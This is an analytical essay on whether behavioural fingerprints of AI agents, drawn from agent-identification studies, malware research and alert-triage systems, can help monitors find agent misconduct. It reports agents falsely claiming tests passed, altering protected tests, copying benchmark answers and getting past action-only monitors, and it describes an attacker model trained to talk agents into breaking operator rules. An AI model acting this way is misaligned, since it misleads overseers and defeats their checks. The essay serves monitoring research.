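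The six trajectories together make one fingerprint of 272 numbers. Some record what happened in a particular version, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit, and others give averages and spreads over all six. 58 of the numbers describe what the agent wrote about its plans and results rather than its actions.

LIDAR stores 15 such fingerprints for each model in each scaffold and compares a new one, x, with points m that it derives from the stored ones:

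d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary, and vary together, when one model repeats the probes. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot between repeats, which seems sensible for any agent fingerprint. Jaccard similarity instead gives every feature the same weight.

The test covered 24 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, so it avoids the main weakness of Oderinwale's sample. LIDAR identified the right model for 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3% of fingerprints in three scaffolds, compared with about 4% for guessing. The best of three methods that work from the model's text got 77.1%, 81.3% and 66.7%. The researchers chose their features and parameters using the first two scaffolds, so the result for the third is particularly good evidence that the design isn't overfitted to those two. They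 still had to collect new references for the third scaffold.

LIDAR also did better than the browser study at detecting unknown models, though the two used different measures. With 16 models on file, it correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of fingerprints from those models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of fingerprints from four models it had never seen. The test was hard because the unseen models came from families already on file, but four is a small sample. One variant of the calibration reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5% but also reduced correct ones to 58.8%.

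*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent by provoking errors and observing how the agent repairs them. The researchers ask the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier containing an invisible character, into a tool call. Models split text into pieces differently, and some garble the string so that the tool rejects it. The agent then tries to repair the call. Llama-3-8B tends to cut the string short and fail again, while Llama-3-70B more often encodes the character correctly. For each model, the researchers estimate how likely each repair is given the previous one, then choose the model under which the observed repairs are most probable.

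This identified six models with 96.0% accuracy, even when the prompt told the other five to pose as GPT-4o. Counting the repairs without their order gave 77.0%. The first error alone did no better than chance at separating pairs of models that split text in the same way. The models are again old, and a scaffold that cleans up strings before passing them on might remove much of the signal.

The simplest design records single tool choices instead of sequences of actions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in *AgentProv* to check whether a company that sells access to a model really serves the one it advertises. They offer the model several tools that do the same thing, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which it picks. They do this 50 times for each of 20 situations, shuffling the order of the tools every time. The fingerprint is a table of how often the model picks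 each tool in each situation.

To compare a suspect service with a trusted copy of the model, they add up the squared differences between the two tables. Up to a constant factor, the statistic is:

T = Σ (p_ref(a) − p_sus(a))²

The sum runs over every option a in every situation. If the trusted model picks the first of two calendars 40 times out of 50 and the suspect picks it 25 times, that situation contributes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. To test whether the total could be due to chance, a program pools the choices within each situation, randomly splits them into two groups of 50 and recalculates T, repeating this 1,000 times. The models count as different if the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. In the example, a random split would rarely produce a gap as wide as 40 against 25.

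AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never declared a model different from itself. Two existing tests that compare text also separated every pair. Tool choices proved more reliable than text when the researchers added a system prompt, as many providers do without saying so. In 15 comparisons of a model with itself under such prompts, AgentProv wrongly declared a difference once (7%), while the text-based tests did so ten times (67%) and eight times (53%). The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and it is some of the better evidence that actions are more stable than words, at least when the action is a single choice from a short list.

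Both the cost and the accuracy of these methods depend on how much behaviour goes into one fingerprint.

| Study | What makes up one fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oderinwale | One trajectory | 85.7% of trajectories correct, nine or ten agents |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | One browsing session | Average F1 of 73% to 79%, 14 models |
| *Who Is Behind the Harness?* | Six trajectories on set tasks | 91% to 99% correct, 24 models |
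| Zhao and colleagues | Repairs from 50 probes | 96.0% correct, six models |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 separate tool choices | All 630 pairs of models told apart |

The repair method shows the dependence most clearly. Its accuracy was 65.2% with one probe, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with fifty. With 100 tool choices instead of 1,000, AgentProv separated only about two thirds of the pairs. Repetition averages out the variation between runs, which is reasonable when the question is about the model. A monitor looking at an incident has one trajectory, on a task that nobody designed as a probe, so the first two rows are the relevant ones.

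### Comparing models that never ran

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare 100 models using 500 recorded trajectories from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Most of the models take no actions themselves. At each of the 10,388 recorded steps, they give every model the history so far and record the probability it assigns to the action that the recorded agent took. One model might give "open the fridge" a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1.

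The logarithms of these probabilities form a list of 10,388 numbers for each model. The researchers subtract the model's average from each number to remove differences in general confidence, then treat the list as the model's coordinates. Models that assign similar relative probabilities to the same actions in the same situations end up close together.

A model that acts for itself soon reaches situations that the recordings don't contain, so distances on the map might not predict real behaviour. Fujikawa and colleagues tested this by letting eight models act and calculating how much more probable each model's trajectories were under its own policy than under another model's. Over the 28 pairs, distances on the map had a rank correlation of 0.95 with this measured divergence, but they overestimated it by a median factor of 7.5.

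Neighbours on the map also acted alike when they were run. On new ALFWorld tasks, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models. The gap was 0.40 for the five models nearest in size. It was still 0.60 when only neighbours from other model families were allowed.

Adding a component to a scaffold, such as a planning step, shifted the model's position on the map, and adding two components produced roughly the sum of their separate shifts. The predicted and actual directions of the combined shift had a median cosine of 0.90 on one benchmark (1 would be the same direction), but only 0.63 on ALFWorld. If scaffolds move fingerprints predictably, a monitor might be able to correct for them, though this is speculative. The study covers only open-weight models because the map needs probabilities that many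 commercial services don't reveal.

The map has a more basic limit for monitoring, because it assigns a position to each combination of model and scaffold but not to individual trajectories. It is still good evidence that a model has dispositions that persist across situations, which the first view of fingerprints assumes.

### From identity to conduct

The studies above are fairly strong evidence that the model behind an agent can be recognised from its actions, but recognising the model is not enough to detect misconduct.

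Knowing a model's identity is sometimes useful for safety in itself. A company may want to know whether a supplier has quietly swapped the model it tested for a cheaper one, and a defender may want to know which model an attacker is using. Identity also gives some information about average behavior. Fujikawa and colleagues predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from the results of the other 99 models and its place on the map. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size alone. The same method might predict how often a model misbehaves, but nobody in these studies tried it, and on a benchmark of web tasks the map did worse than size.

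Even average performance depends on more than the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. Lugoloobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.14, not statistically significant) between how well a model performs and how easily a classifier recognises it. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model for operating screens, answered under 3% of one set of questions correctly but was among the easiest to identify, with an F1 of 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 of 69%.

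The larger difficulty is that a monitor can infer little about a single run from an average. In Anthropic's search for incidents, a perfect test of identity would only have confirmed what the company already knew, that the seven bad runs and the vast number of harmless ones all came from its own models. Here the monitor needs to detect differences between runs of the same model, which a method for identifying models treats as noise.

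Oderinwale's data allow a rough check of how much of that difference a fingerprint picks up. The outcome here is whether the agent solved its task, so this is a test of success and not of harm, but it does at least concern what happened in a particular run. For each of 289 trajectories, a program found the most similar other trajectory and predicted the same outcome. The best representation compared structural patterns in the actions and reached an F1 of 0.347. Distance between action sequences gave 0.274, the agent's own description of its plan gave 0.155, and picking a trajectory at random gave between 0.13 and 0.24. (Language models acting as judges, which seldom agreed with one another, ranged from 0 to 0.363.)

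The actions beat both chance and the agent's own account, but a score of 0.347 is low and may be worse than it looks. The number of trajectories matches that of Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, which solved 23.9% of its tasks. If those are the trajectories and the score refers to successes, a program that predicted success every time would have a precision of 0.239 and a recall of 1, giving a higher F1 of 0.386. Although this kind of record can be used to identify the agent correctly six times out of seven, in this form it is nearly useless for telling the agent's good runs from its bad ones.

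Results from the model trained on Claude 3.7's trajectories support the same conclusion. The model shared 0.204 of its teacher's tool signatures when it succeeded and 0.193 when it failed, so its style hardly depended on the outcome.

A cruder feature, a streak of five or more edits in a row, did better in some cases. Among trajectories from the Moatless scaffold, 80% of those with such a streak failed, compared with 59% of those without one. Claude 3.5 succeeded in 11% of trajectories with a streak and 26% of those without. But someone had to think of looking for repeated edits, which suggests that monitoring may work better by searching for specific worrying behavior than by measuring overall similarity. Oderinwale's software, ProcGrep, supports such searches. It can find, for instance, trajectories in which an agent edited a file and submitted its work without running a test. In a comparison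 with language models, ProcGrep found every match, but only because its own matches were used as the correct answers.

LIDAR comes closest to recording conduct. Its features include whether an agent reported a successful test without having run one, and whether it altered tests that the prompt had told it not to change. Both matter for safety monitoring, whichever agent does them. But LIDAR uses them to identify agents, so an agent that always makes false reports would match its reference and raise no alarm. One could instead train a classifier on the same features with labels for misconduct, and test it on models and scaffolds that were absent from training. None of the attribution studies did this, so their success at identifying models is at most a reason to try it.

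Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection by AgentProv shows a difference in how a service chooses tools but does not prove that the provider has swapped the model or done anything wrong, because a long system prompt can have the same effect.

*PROBE* (2026), which focuses on conduct from the start, describes a system that trains a smaller model to talk a tool-using agent into breaking its operator's rules. It treats a violation as an event in the record of dialogue, tool calls, outputs and system state. Using it in a new field requires a list of that field's policies, along with programs that check each one. The checks can miss violations that depend on meaning, and the tests cover only two environments and two families of target models. But a check for a forbidden refund, for example, gives the same answer whichever model issued the refund, and it needs no stored example of the model's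 usual behavior.

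## The case against, from programs that behave differently on each run

Bayer's and Rieck's teams mostly recorded each malware sample once, so their accuracy figures don't measure whether a second recording of the same sample would have fallen in the same cluster. A monitor also usually has only one recording of an incident. Sceptics argue that if runs of the same program differ about as much as runs of different programs, no choice of features will make a fingerprint reliable.

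### How much one program varies between machines

The best evidence for this comes from malware. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analysed 7.6 million traces that an antivirus company had collected from 5.4 million real computers during 2018. The owners had started the programs themselves, and the antivirus product recorded the programs' behaviour because it couldn't yet tell whether they were harmful. A year later the researchers looked up the verdicts, which gave them 2,424 malware samples, 1,621 potentially unwanted programs and 22,443 benign programs, each run on at least ten machines.

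They described each run as a list of general actions, such as creating a file, and dropped exact repeats. They then counted the actions in each run and measured how much each sample's counts varied across machines within a week. Their main measure was the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which ignores a lot of variation. For example, AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows, has an interquartile range of 0 because it created four files in most of its 62 runs, even though it created only two in six runs and between 17 and 20 in another four.

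Even by this measure, malware varied a great deal. The average trace had about 150 actions, and the median range was 8 actions for benign programs, 19 for unwanted programs and 59 for malware. (A table in the same paper gives 39 for malware, still almost five times the benign figure.) For file creation alone, the range for malware was about 15 times that for benign programs.

Some of the variation in a program's behavior comes from the computer it runs on. If the Ramnit worm starts without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, it runs an exploit to obtain them. The exploit creates many mutexes, which are locks that programs use to coordinate. On other machines the exploit never runs. An analyst who tested the worm only on Windows 7 could mistake the mutexes for its signature and then miss it elsewhere.

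The researchers also compared the parameters of the actions, such as file names and registry keys, using Jaccard similarity. Across machines, the similarity was 0 for every kind of parameter except file extensions, because no complete value appeared in all of a sample's runs. This was also true of benign programs. The zeros overstate the variation, because the researchers had left in details specific to each computer, which a good behavioural profile would remove.

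Comparing runs on the same machine a week apart is fairer. In that comparison, benign programs mostly reused the same parameters, but at least half of the malware samples reused none of their file names or directories.

Avllazagaj and colleagues conclude that for at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run do not appear on other machines. If two runs have 100 distinct actions each and share 70, their Jaccard similarity is 70/130, or 0.54, well below the threshold of 0.7 that Bayer and colleagues used. This comparison is rough because the profiles Bayer and colleagues compared had many more features and used placeholders for random names.

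These results may overstate how much malware varies between runs, because the antivirus product had failed to recognise any of the samples by simpler means, so they may be unusually evasive. The results may also understate the variation, because the traces contain no network activity, which the researchers expect to vary even more. The study also had to leave out self-altering worms such as Allaple, because no single copy turns up on ten machines. Allaple dominated Bayer's accuracy test, so the two studies are partly about different kinds of malware.

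### What the variation does to clusters

Avllazagaj and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by repeating an earlier clustering experiment. They used the compression-based method of Bailey and colleagues, which Bayer's team had compared with its own. They took four traces of each of the 2,424 malware samples, from different machines in the same week, and clustered all 9,696 traces. If the clusters correspond to families, the four traces of a sample should be in the same cluster.

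| Number of clusters containing a sample's four traces | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1% |

These shares imply that two randomly chosen runs of the same sample fall in the same cluster 77% to 81% of the time, depending on how the samples in the second row divide. A monitor that used cluster membership to recognise repeats would therefore miss about one in five, even when the files were identical. Variants of the program would presumably be harder to recognise.

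Bayer's behavioural profiles might do better, since they slightly outperformed the compression method on his team's samples, but this experiment didn't include them. The result is still a good reason to distrust accuracy figures from tests with one trace per sample, because such tests can't reveal this kind of error.

### What a few more machines recover

The same paper also contains the best reply to the sceptic, which is that parts of parameters often recur everywhere even though few complete parameters do. The researchers split file names, paths and commands into tokens at characters such as backslashes and spaces, and discarded tokens that also occurred in benign programs. They then counted how many of a sample's other runs contained at least some of one run's tokens.

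File-name tokens from a single machine matched 82% of the other runs on average. Tokens from three machines matched about 90%, and adding more machines helped little. The gains levelled off at four machines for commands and seven for file paths. Avllazagaj and colleagues therefore recommend running each sample on three to seven differently configured machines, and again after about three weeks, though changing the machine revealed more than waiting did.

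So one run is a poor sample, but a few may be enough to find the stable elements. No file name used by Glupteba, another piece of malware, appeared on all the machines, but one distinctively named mutex did.

However, finding one of a sample's tokens is a much easier test than measuring the similarity of two whole runs. Token matching helps a monitor that searches for specific details more than one that compares complete fingerprints. It may also work less well for agents, although this is an inference. A malware author writes a lock's name into the program once and every copy carries it, whereas an agent can make up a new file name on each run. Two agents that stole credentials from different companies might not share any such detail.

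### Why two runs of an agent differ

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

In practice, a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks first.

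*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same coding task at temperature 0. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run produced a plan to search for a piece of code and the other a plan to check the source. The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both runs used the same tool for their opening search, so a fingerprint of tool names would not have shown where they diverged.

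Tool results can also vary between runs. A log may have grown, for example, or a website may have changed. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in these results can change an agent's trajectory even if the model always picks the most probable token.

Differences also build up in the context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Every result is added to the context, so an early difference affects all later choices. Many scaffolds also shorten a long context by summarising it, and two summaries may keep different details. Bjarnason and colleagues used scaffolds that keep the full context, so their measurements exclude the effect of summarising. Changing the scaffold can alter behaviour even more, as Lugoloobi and colleagues showed in their browsing experiments.

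Parallel sub-agents probably make trajectories vary more between runs. If a scaffold gives parts of a task to several agents at once, the order of calls in the combined log depends on which agent finishes first, even if each agent makes the same calls as in an earlier run. The size of this effect is unclear, because the repeated-run experiments here all used one agent at a time.

### How much repeated runs differ

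Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the variation that comes from the model. He built ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, then had six models do each of 19 office tasks ten times, at temperature 1. To compare two runs, he counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer run

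The average was 0.87. For the arguments, he measured Jaccard similarity at each step, which averaged 0.69. The gap is partly an artefact, because one extra call early in a run shifts every later step and makes identical arguments count as different. But malware showed a similar pattern, with the kinds of action more stable than their parameters.

An average similarity of 0.87 may be too low for fingerprinting. It means two runs differ, on average, by about one call in eight, which is the difference made by skipping the database query in the eight-call timeout repair (1 − 1/8 = 0.875). That omission was enough to bring the similarity of pairs of actions below Bayer's threshold. But the average includes many runs that matched exactly, and most of the models produced only about two different tool sequences in ten runs.

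The tasks were also very short, at about two or three calls each, so it is unsurprising that Yagubyan found 60% of the differences began in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could concentrate on those steps, but a safety monitor that did so would miss misconduct that starts later.

Longer tasks produce more variation. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and read documents. He then gave the same models 50 coding tasks, five times each. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the number of steps as a percentage of the average.

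| Model | Different action sequences in ten runs (questions) | Average steps (coding) | Variation in steps (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

For every model, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences. The models ranked in the same order for consistency on both kinds of task, so a monitor might be able to set a looser threshold for less consistent models.

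Lowering the temperature made runs on the questions more consistent. In a small test at temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of a question. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs in a set of 60,000 coding trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, even at temperature 0. These results are compatible, since a different word in the reasoning need not lead to a different action. However, the coding agents' outcomes also varied. One agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

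Agents also seem to vary most on the tasks they get wrong. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions for which they produced one or two sequences, but on only 41% to 65% of those with four or more. Much of this is because hard questions cause both errors and variation. If agents also tend to misbehave when they are stuck, their fingerprints would be least stable in the cases that matter most. But a wrong answer is not misconduct, and nobody in these studies tested whether misconduct follows the same pattern.

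In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They found that consistency between runs had improved little over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can solve a task in more ways.

They also found that agents tend to repeat the same types of action but not in the same order. This would favour fingerprints that ignore order, but some of the gap they report may come from differences in scale between the two measures. For the timeout repair with the skipped query, their measure of action frequencies gives about 0.93 and their measure of order gives 0.875, even though the remaining actions are in the same order.

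### How many features of behaviour are stable

A defender of fingerprints could answer that we should compare particular features of a sequence, which may be stable even if the whole sequence isn't. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* offers a way to check this. The researchers drew a balanced sample of 27,803 trajectories from a collection of 345,667 and used a language model to label every step with the kinds of behaviour it contained, such as planning. They calculated 211 features from these labels, including how often each behaviour occurs, what tends to follow it, and whether it comes early or late. Another 107 features describe the agent's wording.

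They put the 318 features through three tests, after a statistical adjustment for the effects of task and scaffold. For stability, they randomly divided each model's trajectories on one type of task into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and calculated the correlation r between the halves across all models and tasks. Half the data gives a noisier average, so they corrected for this:

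ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

A feature first needed a ρ of at least 0.7. It then had to show similar differences between models across task types, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. Finally, at least 10% of its remaining variation had to lie between models.

| Test | Features remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 318 |
| Stable within a type of task | 179 |
| Consistent across types of task | 118 |
| Different between models | 79 |

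Only a quarter of the features passed all three tests. But monitoring for misconduct doesn't require features that distinguish models, so the 39 that failed only the last test might still be useful.

The more serious difficulty is that even the 179 stable features are stable as averages. The formula behind the correction can also estimate the reliability of a single trajectory, given the reliability ρ of an average over n of them:

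ρ₁ = ρ / (n − (n − 1)ρ)

For a feature that just passes at 0.7, this gives 0.32 if each average covers five trajectories and 0.07 if it covers thirty. So a feature can describe a model well over many runs but reveal very little about any one of them. The researchers compared different tasks of one type rather than repeated runs of the same task, so some of this noise comes from differences between tasks, which a monitor would also face.

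Of the 107 wording features, 48 passed all three tests, compared with 31 of the 211 features based on behaviour labels. A fingerprint that leaves out the agent's words therefore loses some of the more stable information. The tests selected for features that identify a model, however, so they don't show that wording is better for detecting misconduct. Relying on actions alone also has another weakness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in simulated tests recent models got past monitors that see only actions more often than earlier models did.

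### Storing several runs of an incident

As with malware, a monitoring team could rerun a known incident several times and store either all the resulting fingerprints or only the features they share. This could work well for short tasks. Ten runs in Mehta's question-answering test produced between two and four different sequences on average, so a few stored runs would often cover most of what the agent does. Long coding tasks would need more stored runs, because even the length of a run varies so much.

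Repeating a run also requires the monitor's operator to rebuild the situation, including the tools and the data they returned. Anthropic did this for its most serious incident, so it is possible at least when a company controls the original exercise. The recommendation for malware goes up to seven repeats, which would take about 70 to 240 hours of agent time at 10 to 34 hours a run. A company might spend that long on a serious incident, but not on every alert.

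## The case for sorting alerts with fingerprints without judging by them

The third view is that a monitor should use fingerprints only to decide which trajectories a reviewer reads first, and which are so alike that reading one or two is enough. The reviewer, who may be a person or a stronger model, then decides whether the conduct was harmful. A fingerprint that misses one repeat in five is a poor basis for blocking an agent, but it could still save the reviewer a lot of reading. Computer security has a similar working system, built because analysts receive far more alerts than they can read.

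### How Carbon Filter handles an alert

Many companies run software that raises an alert when a program's behaviour matches a rule for suspicious activity, but most of these alerts are false. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer that received between 38 million and 82 million alerts a day. The system in the paper is the nearest precedent for agents because it applies a similarity hash to the text of commands.

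For each alert, the system hashes the command line (the text that started the program) with TLSH, a method that gives a small distance to texts that share most of their short runs of characters. Two of the paper's example commands open a web page and differ only in the address, Google's or Microsoft's, and the distance between them is 23. A third command, which analysts had marked as suspicious, calls a function in a Windows library and is at distances of 371 and 380 from the other two.

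The example also suggests why a match can't show that a command is safe. If an attacker replaced Google's address with their own server's, the distance would probably still be small.

Oliver and colleagues built the clusters from a month of alerts, about 102 million. These came from 33 million different command lines, which produced 763,000 different hashes, grouped into 16,299 clusters. The clustering program stops enlarging a cluster once its radius passes 50, a limit the researchers chose to balance having few clusters to search against keeping each one uniform. About 99% of the alerts fell into a cluster, and 1,638 clusters held more than half of them. For each cluster, the system also records the usual values of 28 security features, such as the user account and the program's digital signature.

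The system matches each new alert to the nearest cluster centre, using a fast search that finds the right one about 96% of the time. It then compares the alert's security features with the usual values for that cluster, and marks the alert as false only if all of them fit. Alerts that belong to no cluster get a score based on how rare the command and the program's location are. If analysts find a malicious alert in a cluster, the system marks the cluster as contaminated and also scores all later alerts in that cluster.

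Oliver and colleagues say that a command line alone does not justify calling an alert false, because attackers often misuse legitimate software. That is close to the third view. However, Carbon Filter does remove alerts from the queue after the second check, so it goes further than sorting. Two groups of analysts labelled alerts to test it:

| Labels from | False alerts removed | Malicious alerts removed |
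|---|---|---|
| Threat Analysis Unit | 82.5% | 0 of 108 |
| Managed Detection and Response team | 84% | 58 of 1,003 (5.7%) |

In both tests, the ratio of malicious to false alerts in the queue improved about sixfold. The perfect record in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 108 malicious alerts are copies of only 32, which the researchers duplicated to match real proportions. A system that loses 9% of malicious alerts would have about a 5% chance of losing none of 32.

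The paper's introduction says that 0.1% or less of malicious alerts were misclassified, which doesn't match the second row. That figure is consistent with the share of removed alerts that were malicious, which was 58 out of 68,381, or about one in 1,200. At that rate, someone would have to check about 3,500 randomly chosen removed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding a malicious one.

A monitor could hash an agent's shell commands in the same way, but the saving might not be as large. Carbon Filter benefits from ordinary software running nearly the same command on many machines. Agents write their own commands for each task, so those commands may vary more.

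### Keeping up with a day's files

A monitor also has to finish sorting one day's records before the next day's arrive. Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, using files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans them with up to 70 antivirus engines. They wanted high precision even at the expense of recall, because an analyst can read a few samples from a pure cluster and apply the conclusion to the rest, whereas a malware family split across many clusters only causes extra reading.

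The simplest method they tried groups files that share one identical feature, such as VirusTotal's own hash of a file's structure. They compared it with HAC-T, the clustering method in Carbon Filter, on two collections of malware with known families, one for Windows and one for Android. They then timed both methods on real daily submissions, with a 24-hour limit.

| | Grouping by structural hash | HAC-T |
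|---|---|---|
| Precision (Windows, Android) | 98.8%, 94.5% | 99.9%, 98.4% |
| Recall (Windows, Android) | 12.8%, 20.6% | 3.8%, 6.9% |
| Time for 620,000 files | under 1 hour | 9.7 hours |
| Time for 1.4 million files | under 1 hour | 22.4 hours |
| Time for 2.2 million files | under 1 hour | did not finish |

Ordinary hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair, did not finish even on the smallest day's data. A slow implementation may partly explain HAC-T's run times, since its developers reported clustering 10 million files in 2.2 hours on similar hardware.

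Low recall matters more than the case for precision suggests, because it leaves analysts with more clusters to read. The structural hash sorted 9,908 Windows files into 900 clusters, so an analyst who read one file from each would read about an eleventh of the files. HAC-T made 3,899 clusters from the same files, which cuts the reading only by a factor of 2.5, and on the Android files it cut the reading by a factor of 1.4. Grouping by the family name that antivirus products assign had far better recall (75.4% and 89.0%), but those names exist only because someone has already studied the malware, and few such labels exist for agent misconduct.

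Van Liebergen and colleagues also used the groups to look for malware that every engine had missed. Among 235.7 million files, they found about 29,000 clusters in which most files were known to be malicious. These clusters contained 190,000 files that no engine had flagged. In one cluster of 13,172 Android apps, only five had escaped detection, and the researchers suggest passing those five to an analyst to check whether they are malicious. A match between an agent's trajectory and a known incident could prompt the same kind of check, but this is a loose inference because the VirusTotal groups are based on file contents, not behaviour.

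### What a wrong grouping costs

The imagined fingerprint catches all seven runs in Anthropic's incidents but also produces about 481,000 false matches. If each match stopped the agent, the monitor would interrupt about 481,000 legitimate runs. If a match only moved a transcript to the front of the review queue, the seven bad runs would be among about 481,000 transcripts instead of 481 million, and each false match would mean reading one extra transcript.

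Clearing a trajectory because it resembles harmless ones is riskier. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language models that review security alerts, points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack dismissed by mistake can continue undetected. The person whose work is wrongly blocked will complain, but nobody complains about a wrong clearance, so the operator may never learn that the threshold was too loose.

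The difficulty for the third view is that reviewers may never reach the end of the queue, which in effect clears whatever the fingerprint put there. Anthropic's large search carried a similar risk, although it did not use fingerprints. Its filter passed under 2% of the transcripts to Claude, and the finding that there were no other severe incidents depends on the rest being harmless. Staff found the transcripts of the fourth incident, which the first search had missed, only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

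### A harmful trajectory in a large benign group

Imagine that a day's 10,000 trajectories fall into one group of 9,000 routine jobs and a hundred groups of ten, and that a reviewer has time to read 202. The chance that the reviewer reads one particular harmful trajectory depends on where the fingerprint put it:

| Reading plan | If it is in a small group | If it is in the large group |
|---|---|---|
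| 202 at random, ignoring groups | 2% | 2% |
| Two from every group | 20% | 0.02% |
| One from each small group, 102 from the large one | 10% | 1.1% |

Reading two from every group makes the reviewer ten times as likely to find harm in a small group, but ninety times less likely to find it in the large one. Under the last plan, the reviewer loses half of the gain in small groups but is about fifty times as likely to find harm in the large group as under the second plan. So a monitor that sorts by fingerprint should use a good part of its reading on random samples from the biggest groups.

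How much this helps depends on whether the misconduct is repeated. If a share p of a large group is harmful, the chance that m random readings include at least one case is about:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If 90 of the 9,000 trajectories are harmful, p is 0.01, and 102 random readings have a 64% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 readings. But if only one trajectory is harmful, 102 readings have just a 1.1% chance of including it, and no practical amount of random reading would raise that much.

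Reviewers can improve their odds of finding a harmful run by reading the members that fit their group least well. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters every step of an agent's run by its embedding and lets users sample from a cluster's centre, its edge, or a varied selection. Samples from the edge help if the harmful step has an unusual fingerprint. But they would miss an agent that copies out the customer table using the same calls as a routine repair, because a fingerprint of tool names would put that run at the centre.

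For such cases, Carbon Filter has the more promising safeguard. It checks every member of a group on details that the fingerprint leaves out, which takes little compute. For an agent, these details might include how much data a query returned or which outside addresses the agent contacted. These checks work for security alerts, but it is an inference that they would work as well for agents.

### Grouping agent transcripts for review

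Anthropic has clustered transcripts for safety review since at least 2024. Its system Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation, then groups the summaries by their embeddings. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

When a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorised staff read conversations from it, and the company takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, so someone reading one transcript at a time could easily have missed the misconduct. Staff reviewing the cluster concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Clio is not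 useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 used it to cluster about 250,000 conversations with its coding agent, Claude Code, for METR. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises against treating the clusters as validated findings. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, and the clusters' labels tend to describe the most worrying conversations in them. In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, and those tests covered only topics, not judgments about the model's behaviour. The research version also drops small clusters to protect privacy, which would be a serious flaw in a safety monitor. Tamkin and colleagues left that step out of their safety runs.

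*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. It describes a tool that summarises each tool call without project-specific details, places the summaries on a map by their embeddings, and highlights areas where one set of runs has more actions than the others. A set might be all the runs of one model, or all the runs on one kind of task. The tool doesn't label any action as misconduct, so a person looks at the highlighted ones and decides.

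The researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. In Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents could copy the answers from a project's version history. In ImpossibleBench, agents can pass the tasks only by cheating.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
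| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Nobody had known about the flaw in Commit0. After the maintainers fixed it, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. This is good evidence that sorting by similarity can help people find new kinds of misconduct, if they have a suitable set of runs to compare with. But bad sorting can be worse than none. In the SWE-bench column, HDBSCAN took three times as long as random reading, even though the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers.

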